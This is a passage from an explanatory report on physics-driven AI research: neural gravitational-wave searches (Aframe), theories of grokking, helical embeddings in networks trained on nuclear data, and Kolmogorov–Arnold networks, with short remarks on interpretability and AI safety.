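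LIGO's two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, record the slight stretching of space as a gravitational wave passes. Physicists can use general relativity to calculate the waves that merging black holes produce. The standard way to find these signals is therefore matched filtering, which compares the data with predicted waveforms, called templates.

The computer first rescales the data so that the noise is equally strong at every frequency. It then slides each template h along the data d, multiplies the two point by point, and adds up the products:

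ρ(t) = Σ d(s + t) h(s).

If the template is scaled so that its squared values add up to one, ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Random noise gives a ρ of around 1, while a matching signal adds to ρ at every point. For example, a signal only 8% as strong as the noise, spread over 10,000 points, gives a ρ of about 0.08 × √10,000, or 8. No other linear filter gives a higher signal-to-noise ratio for a known waveform in steady noise.

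The drawback is that a search needs about a million templates to cover the many combinations of mass and spin that black holes and neutron stars can have, which can take up to 1,000 processor cores. Aframe replaces the templates with one neural network. It takes in 1.5 seconds of data from both detectors and produces a single score for whether the data contain a merger. Its developers, who are mostly at MIT and the University of Minnesota, trained it on real detector noise with simulated signals added to some of the examples.

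Aframe ran live during the second half of LIGO's fourth observing run and contributed to 23 public alerts, all for black hole mergers, as Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity*. These alerts show that Aframe works on live data, but they do not yet include any events that the template searches missed.

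At the same false-alarm rate, Aframe is about as sensitive as matched filtering for black holes above roughly 25 solar masses. It does worse on lighter objects, as its developers had already found in *A machine-learning pipeline for real-time detection of gravitational waves* (2024). Lighter pairs spiral together more slowly, so much of their signal falls outside the 1.5-second window.

### Compressing a long signal

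Neutron-star mergers are the hardest case because their signals can last minutes. A minute of LIGO data contains about 123,000 numbers per detector, and neural networks tend to learn poorly from inputs that long. Speed also matters most for these mergers because they can give off light that fades quickly. In 2017, astronomers observed one with both gravitational-wave detectors and telescopes.

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues got around this with some physics. As two neutron stars approach each other, the wave rises in frequency, and the timing of that rise depends mostly on one combination of their masses m₁ and m₂, the chirp mass:

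M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5).

Two stars of 1.4 solar masses each have a chirp mass of about 1.22 solar masses. For any chirp mass, a simple formula gives the phase Ψ(f) of the wave at each frequency f. The computer multiplies each frequency component of the data by e^(−iΨ(f)), which cancels the predicted delays between low and high frequencies. If the guessed chirp mass is about right, most of the signal collapses into a short pulse near the moment of merger.

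The true chirp mass is unknown, so the computer tries 100 values and keeps the 10 with the strongest combined peaks in the two detectors. The network then receives the last 1.5 seconds of those 10 versions from each detector. This hybrid method replaces a million detailed templates with 100 very simple ones and uses a network to evaluate the results.

The team tested it on data from the third observing run, to which LIGO scientists had added simulated signals to rehearse for the fourth run. The table shows how many of 1,790 fairly strong neutron-star signals each search found. The other four searches use matched filtering.

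| Search | Found at one false alarm a month | Found at one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Aframe | 671 | 572 |
| MBTA | 648 | 619 |
| GstLAL | 528 | 497 |
| SPIIR | 462 | 414 |
| PyCBC | 286 | 187 |

Aframe found the most signals when the limit was one false alarm a month, roughly the standard for public alerts in the fourth run, but it found fewer than MBTA when the limit was one a year. Aframe lost 15% of its detections under the stricter limit and MBTA lost only 4%, so Aframe has more trouble separating weaker signals from the most convincing noise. It did best on heavy neutron stars, whose signals are shorter. At the monthly limit, it found 34 pairs in which both stars were above 1.9 solar masses, while MBTA found 19.

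The results for the other searches date from the rehearsal and don't include later improvements. Still, the matched-filter searches differ more from one another than the best of them differs from Aframe, so it is fair to call Aframe competitive. It needs one mid-range GPU and takes about 4.7 seconds to register a candidate, compared with about 10 for the standard searches. This neutron-star version has not yet run live.

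IAIFI's claim to Aframe is weak. The July 2026 paper acknowledges the fast-AI institute A3D3 and LIGO's own funding, but not IAIFI. The connection is through people, mainly Phil Harris, a co-author who sits on IAIFI's steering committee. Aframe roughly matches the sensitivity of existing searches with less computing, so it is not strong evidence that AI has made LIGO more sensitive.

### False alarms and missed events

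Any program that searches for unusual data will also pick out faults in the instrument or in the processing. Missed events are even harder to count than these false alarms, because nobody knows how many real events there were.

LAISS relies on astronomers to weed out false alarms. It sends them one to five candidates a night, few enough to check by hand. In its first two months of live operation, it processed about 1,200 objects and flagged 45. Six of those were active or possibly active galaxies, which the team wasn't looking for. Of the 21 flagged objects that had spectra, Aleo and colleagues judged 17 to be real anomalies. Common causes of false alarms include gaps in the light curve and matches to the wrong galaxy.

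To estimate how many anomalies LAISS misses, the team tested it on 455 classified events held out of training. According to the catalog labels, 52 were anomalies. LAISS flagged 29 events, including 15 of the 52, so about half its flags were right and it missed 71% of the anomalies. The team then inspected all 455 events and changed the labels of 16 from normal to anomalous. With the new labels, 26 of the 29 flags were right and LAISS missed 62% of the 68 anomalies.

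The improvement calls for some caution. The team relabeled 11 of the 14 supposedly normal events that LAISS had flagged but only five of the 389 it hadn't. LAISS may be good at finding mistakes in the catalog, but the reviewers may also have looked harder for something odd in the flagged events if they knew which ones those were.

Even the 62% excludes events that were never given to the forest. The team built its database only from objects with a known host galaxy and enough observations. Those and other quality cuts removed 42% of the likely supernovae, including many in very faint galaxies, where some of the rarest and brightest explosions tend to occur. Matching objects to their host galaxies is still a problem. *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)* (2026) describes a newer search of ZTF alerts with autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal data and so rebuild unusual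 data badly. The autoencoder that uses object features preferentially flagged sources with a wrong or missing host galaxy.

LIGO's researchers can measure false alarms much better because they have two detectors. A real wave reaches both within about 10 milliseconds. If they shift one detector's data by more than that, any event that then appears in both at once must be coincidental noise. Repeating this with many shifts turned about a month of data into 10 years of background for the neutron-star search. If n background events in T years score at least as high as a candidate, the candidate's false-alarm rate is n/T.

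Gupta and colleagues doubled that rate because they also run a separate search for black holes, in which noise can also produce candidates. If five background events in 10 years rank at least as high as a candidate, its rate is therefore one a year. An earlier search for black holes, *A machine learning-enabled search for binary black hole mergers* (2025), used 100 years of background and could measure much lower rates. The method works as long as the noise in the two detectors is independent, so a disturbance that hit both together could still be mistaken for a signal.

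The developers also trained the network to reject faults. In some training examples they put a simulated signal in only one detector's data, or swapped the signals between the two detectors, and labeled the result as noise. The network therefore had to learn that a real signal appears consistently in both.

Aframe's developers could measure its miss rate by adding simulated mergers to real noise and counting how many it found. LAISS's developers can't do this for kinds of explosion that nobody has seen. In the rehearsal data, even at the looser limit, Aframe missed 63% of the neutron-star signals and MBTA missed 64%. These figures cover only mergers that behave as general relativity predicts. Both methods could miss a source with an unexpected waveform, and the measured rates would not reflect it. LIGO used a different machine-learning search in its fourth run to look for such signals.

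## Explaining sudden learning in neural networks with physics

In its second phase, IAIFI wants to do more "physics of AI," which largely overlaps with the three kinds of "science of AI" that Jesse Thaler described in a 2026 MIT News interview, *On the future of AI and the mathematical and physical sciences*. In science driving AI, researchers use scientific reasoning to design AI methods, as Shanahan's group did when it built gauge symmetry into its flows. In science inspiring AI, a hard scientific problem leads to a new algorithm, as LHCb's trigger led to monotonic networks. In science explaining AI, researchers use scientific tools to understand how AI systems work.

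Thaler was summarizing *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025), a community paper that came out of an NSF-funded workshop in March 2025. He and Marisa LaFleur, IAIFI's managing director, helped organize the workshop. The paper argues that physical scientists are good at finding simple principles behind complicated systems, and that a neural network is one such system. Ferguson and colleagues also complain that funders don't treat such research as a core part of the physical sciences. Their paper is therefore partly an appeal for money, and Thaler and LaFleur run an institute that does this work.

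In *Centaur Science*, a talk in Paris, Thaler (2026) summed up IAIFI's attempts to explain AI in two questions: "How do machines learn? What do they learn?" His examples were grokking (a kind of sudden learning) and a set of networks trained on data about atomic nuclei. Mike Williams worked on both with Ouail Kitouni and Niklas Nolte, the other two inventors of the LHCb trigger network.

### Learning long after memorizing

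Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described grokking in January 2022. They gave small networks arithmetic tables with some of the entries missing. The networks soon learned every entry they were shown but did no better than chance on the missing ones. Researchers would normally stop training at that point, because a network that has memorized its training data rarely gets better at anything else. When Power's group kept training, in one case for about a thousand times as many steps, accuracy on the missing entries rose to nearly 100%.

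Four months later, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation based on how a network arranges numbers internally. It simplified the task to ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 9, which gives 55 possible pairs if 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as the same.

Their network gives each number k an embedding E_k, a short list of values that works like a position in space. To add two numbers, it adds their positions and passes the total to a decoder, a small neural network trained to produce the right answer. Each answer is represented by an arbitrary code, so the codes don't indicate that 14 comes after 13. The positions start out random, and training adjusts both them and the decoder.

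Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 makes 14 and has never seen 5 + 9. If the positions satisfy

E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉,

the decoder receives the same total for both sums and gives the same answer, so it gets 5 + 9 right the first time. The four positions then form a parallelogram. If the numbers sit at equal distances along a straight line, every possible parallelogram is present, and the network can solve any sum whose answer it has met in training.

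Training can produce this order because some training sums share an answer. When 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set, the network can get both right by moving their totals together. It can also memorize, leaving the totals apart while the decoder learns the same answer for both places, but this doesn't help it with other sums.

### Equations of motion for numbers

Physicists often replace a complicated system with an effective theory, a simpler set of equations that keeps only the most important quantities. Liu and colleagues left out the decoder and followed only the positions. They assumed that training lowers an effective loss,

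ℓ = (1/Z) × average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²,

where the average runs over all pairs of training sums with the same answer (i + j = m + n), and Z is the sum of |E_k|² over all the numbers. The positions then move according to

dE_i/dt = −∂ℓ/∂E_i,

much like particles connected by springs. Z and the average position stay constant, so the numbers can't all collapse to a single point.

These equations are linear, so any disorder in the positions is a mixture of patterns that each shrink as e^(−λt) at their own rate λ. Two patterns always have a rate of zero, because moving or stretching the whole line doesn't disturb the even spacing. The slowest of the other patterns, with rate λ₃, determines how long the network takes to put the numbers in order. With a step size of η, that pattern shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(λ₃η) steps, and the network in the example needed about three times that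 many steps.

If λ₃ is also zero, the training sums don't fix the order at all. The numbers 0 to 3, for example, have ten sums. If the training set includes 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 have to be evenly spaced, but 3 could be anywhere. Including 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 as well puts 3 in line with the others. A network that has also trained on 0 + 3 can then solve 1 + 2, even though that sum wasn't in its training set.

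For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts a sharp change when the network trains on about 40% of the sums, or 22 of the 55. Below that point, λ₃ is usually zero and the network never generalizes, while adding more sums above it raises λ₃ and shortens the delay. Liu and colleagues then trained real networks and measured how long they took to form 95% of the possible parallelograms. The time rose sharply near 40% and fell as they added data beyond that. The theory predicted the trend but not the exact number of steps, perhaps because it leaves out the decoder.

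The 40% threshold is the most impressive part of the work. Anyone can calculate it from the list of training sums before training a network, and it could have turned out wrong. But the test was easy, because the researchers had built addition into the network and it only had to learn where to put the numbers.

### The four regimes

The effective theory explains when a network can generalize, but not why it often memorizes first. To study this, Liu and colleagues put the decoder back, trained the network on 45 sums, and tested it on the other 10. They kept the step size for the positions at 0.001 and varied the decoder's from 0.00001 to 0.01. They also varied the decoder's weight decay, which shrinks its parameters a little at every step and so discourages complicated solutions. They sorted the results into four regimes, according to whether the network reached 90% accuracy within 100,000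 steps.

| Regime | 90% on training sums | 90% on unseen sums | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

When they plotted the regimes on a chart of step size against weight decay, each filled its own region, as ice, water and steam do on a chart of temperature against pressure. A fast decoder with little weight decay memorizes, because it learns answers for the random starting positions before the positions have time to move. A fast decoder with too much weight decay can't fit the training sums, a regime called confusion. In grokking, which lies between comprehension and memorization, the decoder memorizes first, but the positions keep moving and eventually line up.

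On this account, badly chosen settings cause grokking, and a researcher can eliminate it by changing them. Liu and colleagues did so in a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, that was learning addition modulo 53 (in which the numbers wrap around after 52, like hours on a clock). Weight decay in the decoder made the network generalize much sooner. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay. They also produced grokking in a network that reads handwritten digits, where nobody had seen it before.

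Thaler's talk described this work as understanding grokking "as phase transition". The comparison is loose for the boundary between comprehension and grokking, because the researchers chose to put it at a delay of 1,000 steps, whereas the freezing point of water doesn't depend on anyone's choice. The 40% threshold is closer to a real phase transition, because below it the equations usually have no unique solution. But with only 55 sums, the change is a steep slope rather than a jump.

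IAIFI has a strong claim to this work. All six researchers listed the institute as an affiliation, and the project brought together particle physicists (Williams, Kitouni and Nolte) and Max Tegmark's AI group, as the NSF had hoped. The work was also cheap. Its main expense was people's time, since the experiments ran for a few days on one workstation with two graphics processors.

### Other explanations of the delay

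Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different explanation in 2023. They argued that a network can contain two solutions at once, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The network learns the memorizing solution faster, but that solution needs larger parameters for every extra training example. The generalizing solution needs parameters of the same size however many examples there are. With enough data, it needs smaller parameters than the memorizing solution, so weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it.

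This theory also predicts a minimum amount of data. Unlike the 2022 theory, it predicts that a network that has already grokked should get worse on unseen cases if it continues training on too few examples, because memorizing becomes the more efficient solution again. Varma's group tried this and saw it happen. In Liu's equations, removing examples removes some of the springs, but nothing pushes the numbers back into disorder. The effective theory is therefore incomplete at best. The two explanations are still compatible, since an orderly arrangement of numbers may be what makes the generalizing solution efficient.

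*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) raised a harder problem for both by reporting grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves that has no layers or embeddings. A theory about how networks arrange their embeddings can't explain a delay in a method that has none. Grokking may therefore have several causes, and the 2022 account may describe only one.

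Neel Nanda and colleagues also showed in 2023 that the learning is less sudden than it looks. They analyzed a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 and found that it turned numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometric identities. Knowing this method let them measure its strength throughout training. It grew steadily for thousands of steps while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low, and accuracy jumped only when the network discarded what it had memorized.

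Researchers were still proposing new theories of grokking in 2026. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) splits grokking into learning a representation and learning a readout, which is similar to Liu's division between positions and decoder. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) attributes grokking mainly to weight decay, which it says causes the network to learn new features.

### Do large language models grok?

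Large language models are not usually trained under the conditions for grokking. Power's networks went through the same small table thousands of times. During its main stage of training, a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so it has much less chance to memorize everything and then reorganize.

Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou of the University of Maryland looked for the effect anyway in 2025. They studied copies of OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters, that had been saved during its training. For some groups of training text, the model's loss had leveled off well before its scores improved on related tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Different groups reached this stage at different times, so the average loss showed no single jump. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, and Li's team found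 that similar texts increasingly took similar routes during the delay. This resembles the growing order in Liu's embeddings.

They called this grokking, but it is a weaker effect than the original. Before the improvement, the model had not fitted its training text perfectly, and its test scores were not at chance. It was also training on new text throughout, so the later improvement could have come from that text rather than from reorganizing what it had memorized.

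In 2025, Roman Abramov and colleagues trained a small transformer on facts from Wikipedia and asked it questions that required combining two of them. Its accuracy eventually reached as high as 95% to 100%, but only after they added many artificial facts so that the training data contained enough worked combinations. This fits the idea of a minimum amount of data and suggests that ordinary text often falls short of it. The evidence that large language models grok in the original sense is still weak.

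### A formula for the energy of a nucleus

Nuclear data gave Williams's group a harder test than addition. The data come from real measurements, but physicists understand much of the pattern in them, so they can compare what a network learns with what they already know.

The main quantity is the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart into separate protons and neutrons. A nucleus with Z protons and N neutrons has A = Z + N particles in all. Since the 1930s, physicists have estimated its binding energy by treating it as a drop of liquid:

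E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z(Z−1)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N−Z)²/A + a_P δ/A^(1/2).

In the volume term, each particle adds about the same energy, because the strong force reaches only its neighbors. The surface term corrects for particles at the edge, which have fewer neighbors. The Coulomb term accounts for the electric repulsion between protons. The asymmetry term lowers the energy of nuclei with unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term has δ = 1 if Z and N are both even, −1 if both are odd, and 0 otherwise.

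Iron-56 has 26 protons and 30 neutrons. The table uses one common set of textbook coefficients, in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

| Term | Calculation for iron-56 | Energy (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 15.75 × 56 | +882.0 |
| Surface | 17.8 × 56^(2/3) | −260.5 |
| Coulomb | 0.711 × 26 × 25 / 56^(1/3) | −120.8 |
| Asymmetry | 23.7 × 4² / 56 | −6.8 |
| Pairing | 11.18 / 56^(1/2) | +1.5 |
| Total | | 495.4 |

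The measured value is 492.3 MeV, so the formula is about 0.6% too high. That is good accuracy for a formula with five coefficients, but not enough for astrophysics. To calculate how exploding stars and colliding neutron stars make heavy elements such as gold, physicists need errors of roughly 0.1 MeV, about 30 times smaller than the formula's typical error of 3 MeV.

### Reading the network

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict up to ten properties of 3,363 nuclei from only the number of protons (Z) and the number of neutrons (N). As in the addition network, each value of Z and each value of N had its own embedding, which started out random.

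An embedding can have a thousand or more values, too many to look at directly. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out. When they plotted the embeddings along the top three directions, the neutron numbers formed a helix, with consecutive numbers such as 50 and 51 next to each other along the coil.

Such pictures can mislead, because principal component analysis sometimes produces waves from data that contain none. Kitouni and colleagues therefore tested whether the network was using the structure they saw. When they set all but the first few components to zero, the network still made most of its predictions well. They then fitted an ideal helix to the points and distorted it. Making it 20% longer raised the predicted energy per particle by a nearly constant amount, as a larger volume term would. Making it 50% wider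 made the energy drop more steeply on either side of the most stable nucleus, as a larger asymmetry term would.

They also compared the network's last internal layer with known formulas. One component closely matched the volume term and another the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that matched a shell-model correction missing from the liquid-drop formula. In the shell model, nuclei are especially stable when Z or N is a "magic number" such as 28, 50 or 82.

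### Why a helix

*The DNA of nuclear models* (Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2025) explained the shape using a simpler network trained only on binding energies. In that network, the protons and neutrons formed two intertwined helices.

The position along the axis is proportional to Z on one helix and N on the other. Adding the two gives A, which the volume term, the largest in the formula, depends on. The asymmetry term depends on N − Z, which the network gets from the angles. Each extra proton or neutron turns its point by a fixed angle ω, and the network can combine the two angles into one that depends only on N − Z. If the typical element has 30 known isotopes (versions with different numbers of neutrons), ω is about 360°/30, or 12°. For iron-56, where N − Z is 4, the combined angle is then 48°.

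A straight line could store the same information, but weight decay, which pulls every embedding toward the center like a spring, favors the coil. The need for accurate predictions keeps the embeddings apart, and points on a circle can stay close to the center and still be distinct. The network can also reuse the same circle all the way up the axis, because N − Z is the same for nuclei with 20 protons and 24 neutrons as for those with 26 and 30.

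Richardson and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they froze a trained network and changed the radius of the helices, and the asymmetry term changed by the same factor. Second, they trained a network on invented nuclei with no electric repulsion, which made protons and neutrons interchangeable, and the lopsided double helix became almost symmetric.

The helix is therefore a real part of how these networks calculate, but it depends on how the researchers trained them, so it isn't a discovery about nuclei. When Kitouni and colleagues turned off weight decay, the neutron numbers formed a smooth curve with no helix, and the network predicted unseen nuclei about as well.

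### A forgotten rule

The more useful discovery came from the smaller corrections in the network's last layer. Richardson and colleagues found that these were close to

F_Z(Z) + F_N(N),

one correction that depends only on the number of protons plus one that depends only on the number of neutrons. Robert Jaffe, later an MIT physicist, had worked out the same rule as an undergraduate at Princeton and published it with others in 1969, but nuclear physicists had apparently forgotten it. It holds because protons and neutrons fill separate sets of energy levels, which barely change from one nucleus to the next.

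Physicists often correct a theoretical model's prediction for a nucleus using the model's errors for nearby nuclei. The rule implies that the best guides for iron-56 are nuclei that share its 26 protons or its 30 neutrons, such as iron-57 and manganese-55. Nuclei that differ in both, such as cobalt-58, should help much less.

Richardson and colleagues tried this on WS4, which they consider the most accurate nuclear-mass model without AI. Its typical error was 0.279 MeV. Correcting it with the four nearest nuclei that shared Z or N reduced the error to 0.175 MeV, while using the four nearest that shared neither reduced it only to 0.277 MeV. A version that also used nuclei two steps away gave the lowest error.

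| Method | Typical error in binding energy (MeV) |
|---|---|
| Liquid-drop formula | 3.0 |
| Improved formula with Jaffe's rule applied everywhere | 0.37 |
| WS4 | 0.28 |
| Earlier neural network, trained on several properties | 0.13 |
| WS4 with local corrections from Jaffe's rule | 0.115 |

All these errors are root-mean-square values for the same 2,325 nuclei. The team left each nucleus out when fitting the network and the corrections used to predict it. The network had about half the error of the best physics model, but a physics model corrected with an understandable rule did slightly better than the network. This is the best example so far of an explained network leading to better physics. The rule had already been published, but nobody had been using it this way.

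### Nuclei that nobody has measured

Physicists most need predictions for very unstable nuclei, where they have few or no measurements nearby. The corrections work less well there. For nuclei with 20 to 24 measured neighbors within two steps, the error was 0.094 MeV, about the same as the 0.093 MeV from an older method based on known patterns. With 10 or fewer neighbors, the error rose to 0.207 MeV, which was clearly better than the older method's 0.293 MeV but still about twice what astrophysicists need.

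Other networks have the same problem. *Physics-structured cooperative neural network for baseline-free nuclear mass modeling* (2026) reports an error of 0.269 MeV for all 3,558 nuclei in its dataset, including those used for training. The error was 0.419 MeV for known nuclei held out of training and 0.728 MeV for 122 nuclei beyond the known ones. Richardson and colleagues had warned that published errors are hard to compare because many include training data. Their own network had an error below 0.01 MeV on its training nuclei.

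The explanations may also become less reliable near the edges of the chart of nuclei. *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2026) tested a different network, which adds up contributions from known physical quantities. When its developers retrained it several times, the contributions varied by less than 0.2% of the binding energy over most of the chart. They varied more for light nuclei and those with many neutrons, where data are scarce.

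*Learning Nuclear Structure with AI* (Giacalone, Trifinopoulos and Williams, September 2026) describes a new version of the original network, built to study the size of nuclei, one of the properties the original predicted. For 868 nuclei whose radii it had not seen, the new version's typical error in the charge radius was 0.0147 femtometers. A network trained on radii alone had an error of 0.0760 femtometers, about five times as large, so learning several properties together greatly improved accuracy. The new version was about as accurate as two specialized nuclear models. This is consistent with Thaler's claim that these networks are "often better than specialized nuclear models" only if "often" allows for cases where they are equally good.

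The network's predictions differ from those models' for some nuclei whose radii nobody has measured. For nickel with 40 to 50 neutrons, for example, the network predicts kinks in the radius where the models predict a smooth curve. New measurements could show which is right. Giacalone and colleagues have not yet worked out how the network computes its radii, so for now this newer version is much less well understood than the one with the double helix.

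Both the 2024 and 2025 papers acknowledge IAIFI's first-phase grant, and Williams and most of his co-authors belonged to the institute. The work needed people who knew both nuclear physics and the research on grokking, so IAIFI can reasonably claim much of the credit.

### From small networks to large ones

Thaler said in his March interview that the science of AI could transform how people "understand, develop, and control AI systems". Liu and colleagues hoped in 2022 that tools from physics would make models more transparent and predictable, which they called crucial for the safety of advanced AI.

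The work has already helped interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Networks trained on arithmetic became a standard test case because researchers can check a proposed explanation completely. Studying them also showed that a network can change a great deal internally while its test scores stay flat. This matters for safety because tests alone may miss an ability that is still forming. However, Nanda's group could track the hidden progress only because it had already worked out the method the trained network used. A company training a new model would not know in advance what to measure.

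A network that adds numbers below 53 may have little in common with one that writes software, and explanations don't always carry over even between small networks. Ziqian Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Jacob Andreas found in 2023 that networks trained on the same modular addition task can learn different methods, depending on their design and settings. Some add angles, as on a clock. Others average two points on a circle and read the answer from the slice where the average lands, which the researchers called the pizza method.

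Still, some of the findings have carried over to larger networks. In 2025, Tegmark and Subhash Kantamneni, who had worked on the first nuclear network, reported that three language models with six to eight billion parameters also place numbers on a helix. The helix coils at several rates at once, including once every 10 numbers and once every 100, which suits decimal arithmetic. When the researchers altered it, the models' answers to addition problems changed as expected. This is strong evidence that researchers can learn from small networks what to look for in larger ones.

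Small networks trained only on modular addition don't show everything that a larger model does. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, another computed the last digit, and the model combined the two results. A network trained only on modular addition would have little use for the estimate.

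Another part of the physics of AI begins with very large networks. James Halverson, a physicist at Northeastern, works largely on similarities between neural networks and the interactions of particles, according to Northeastern Global News. If a network has random parameters and infinitely wide layers, its outputs follow the same mathematics as a field of particles that don't interact. In a network of finite width, the corrections look like interactions between the particles. These corrections shrink as the network gets wider, so the theory is simpler for bigger networks. But it works best before training. In the simplest infinitely wide networks, the internal features hardly change during training, so these networks could never rearrange their embeddings as Liu's did.

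Control is the weakest part of the claim. Researchers can prevent grokking in a small network by changing its settings, and they can change the sums a language model produces by moving points on a helix. But people who worry about advanced AI want to detect and change things like dishonesty or dangerous goals, which are much harder to define than a sum. Kitouni's group recognized the volume and pairing terms because physicists had written them down in the liquid-drop formula about 90 years earlier, and researchers have no equivalent formula for dishonesty. The group also cautioned that a pattern inside a network may not correspond to any simple theory, and that nobody has a good way to measure how well people understand one.

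## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In April 2024, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and six colleagues proposed the Kolmogorov–Arnold network in *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), naming it after the theorem that inspired its design. Researchers can sometimes read this type of network directly as a formula, even without a known formula to compare it with. Five of the eight had IAIFI funding, including Liu, who had also led the 2022 work on grokking.

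### The theorem

In the 1950s, the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed how to build any continuous function of several variables, on a bounded domain, from addition and continuous functions of one variable. For n inputs between 0 and 1,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ),

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. A function of two variables therefore needs ten inner functions φ, whose outputs combine into five sums, and five outer functions Φ.

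The theorem would suit machine learning if its inner functions were smooth, because a smooth curve in one variable is easy to learn. But they can be extremely jagged, even fractal, and then no network can learn them in practice. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio called the theorem "irrelevant" to neural networks in the title of a 1989 paper.

Liu and colleagues were more hopeful because most functions in science are smooth and combine a few simple steps. They compared their attitude to that of physicists, who often care more about typical cases than worst cases. They also allowed any number of layers, which can make the curves smoother. The theorem inspired these deeper networks but doesn't guarantee that they work, because it covers only two layers.

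### Curves instead of weights

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) learns a separate curve for each connection, and its nodes only add, whereas an ordinary network learns a weight for each connection and applies a fixed curve at each node. Output j of a KAN layer with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on is Σ_i φ_ji(x_i), where φ_ji is the curve on the connection from input i to output j.

Each curve is mostly a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly:

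φ(x) = w_b b(x) + w_s Σ cᵢBᵢ(x).

Here b is a fixed smooth function, and each Bᵢ is a small bump that covers a few neighboring intervals of x. Training adjusts the bump heights cᵢ and the weights w_b and w_s. More intervals let the learned curve follow finer detail.

Multiplication shows how such a network can combine variables when its nodes can only add. It uses the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

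In the first layer, straight-line curves give one node x + y and another x − y. In the second, one curve squares the first number and divides the result by 4, and another does the same to the second number and makes the result negative. The last node adds the two results. For x = 3 and y = 5, the middle nodes hold 8 and −2, and the output is 16 − 1 = 15, the product of x and y.

When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply x and y, one middle node computed x + y and the other computed x² + y². The network combined them using the identity (x + y)² − (x² + y²) = 2xy. The researchers could see this from the network's curves, which were all straight lines or parabolas.

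To make a network readable, they add a penalty to the loss that pushes unimportant curves toward zero, and then delete the nodes that contribute little. A user, or the software, matches each remaining curve to a known function such as a sine or a logarithm. In one test, they trained a KAN with five middle nodes on values of exp(sin(πx) + y²). Four of the nodes were unnecessary, and the software recovered the right formula, with 3.14 in place of π.

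### The original experiments

If a function has a smooth representation of this kind, the theory predicts that a KAN with cubic splines has an error proportional to 1/G⁴, where G is the number of intervals in each curve. Doubling G should then cut the error by a factor of 16. In the test with exp(sin(πx) + y²), the typical error fell roughly as 1/G³, so doubling G cut it by a factor of about eight.

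Liu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks on 15 special functions, such as the Bessel functions that describe a vibrating drumhead. The best KAN had a lower error on all of them, by a median factor of about five. On 27 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two designs did about equally well.

One of Feynman's formulas gives the sum of two velocities in special relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv), with velocities as fractions of the speed of light. The researchers had designed a five-layer KAN for it by hand, but pruning produced one with two layers. Two layers are enough because the formula equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Physicists already use artanh u, which they call rapidity, to combine velocities by addition. The KAN was easier to interpret, but the best ordinary network had a little over half the error of the best KAN.

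To test KANs on differential equations, the team chose the Poisson equation, which describes electric fields and steady heat flow. A two-layer KAN with about 100 parameters had a mean squared error of 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary network with about 10,000 parameters. The KAN's typical error was therefore about a tenth as large. Liu and colleagues admitted that the test might favor KANs because the exact solution was a short formula, sin(πx) sin(πy²).

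The knot-theory example came from earlier work in which DeepMind used a neural network to help mathematicians find a new theorem about knots. The task is to predict a knot's signature, which is a whole number, from 17 of its other properties.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ordinary network | About 300,000 | 78.0% |
| KAN | About 200 | 81.6% |
| Later ordinary network from Georgia Tech | 60 | About 80% |

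The third result came soon after Liu's team released its paper, and the team added it to a later version. The result removes most of the case for KANs in this example because it shows that the problem never needed a large network. KANs did make it easy to see which of the 17 properties mattered. The team also trained 200 KANs to look for any relations among the properties and found three, all of which mathematicians already knew.

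### Comparisons on equal terms

A KAN has fewer connections than an ordinary network of similar accuracy, but each connection needs more parameters and computation. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) calculated both in *KAN or MLP* (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary network). With five intervals and cubic splines, their formulas give 11 parameters per connection instead of one, and about 260 arithmetic operations instead of two. They then compared the designs at equal numbers of parameters and at equal amounts of computation.

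| Task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | Ordinary network better on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
| Images | 8 | Ordinary network better on all |
| Audio | 2 | Ordinary network better on both |
| Text | 2 | Ordinary network better on 1, no clear winner on 1 |
| Formulas, equal parameters | 8 | KAN better on 7 |
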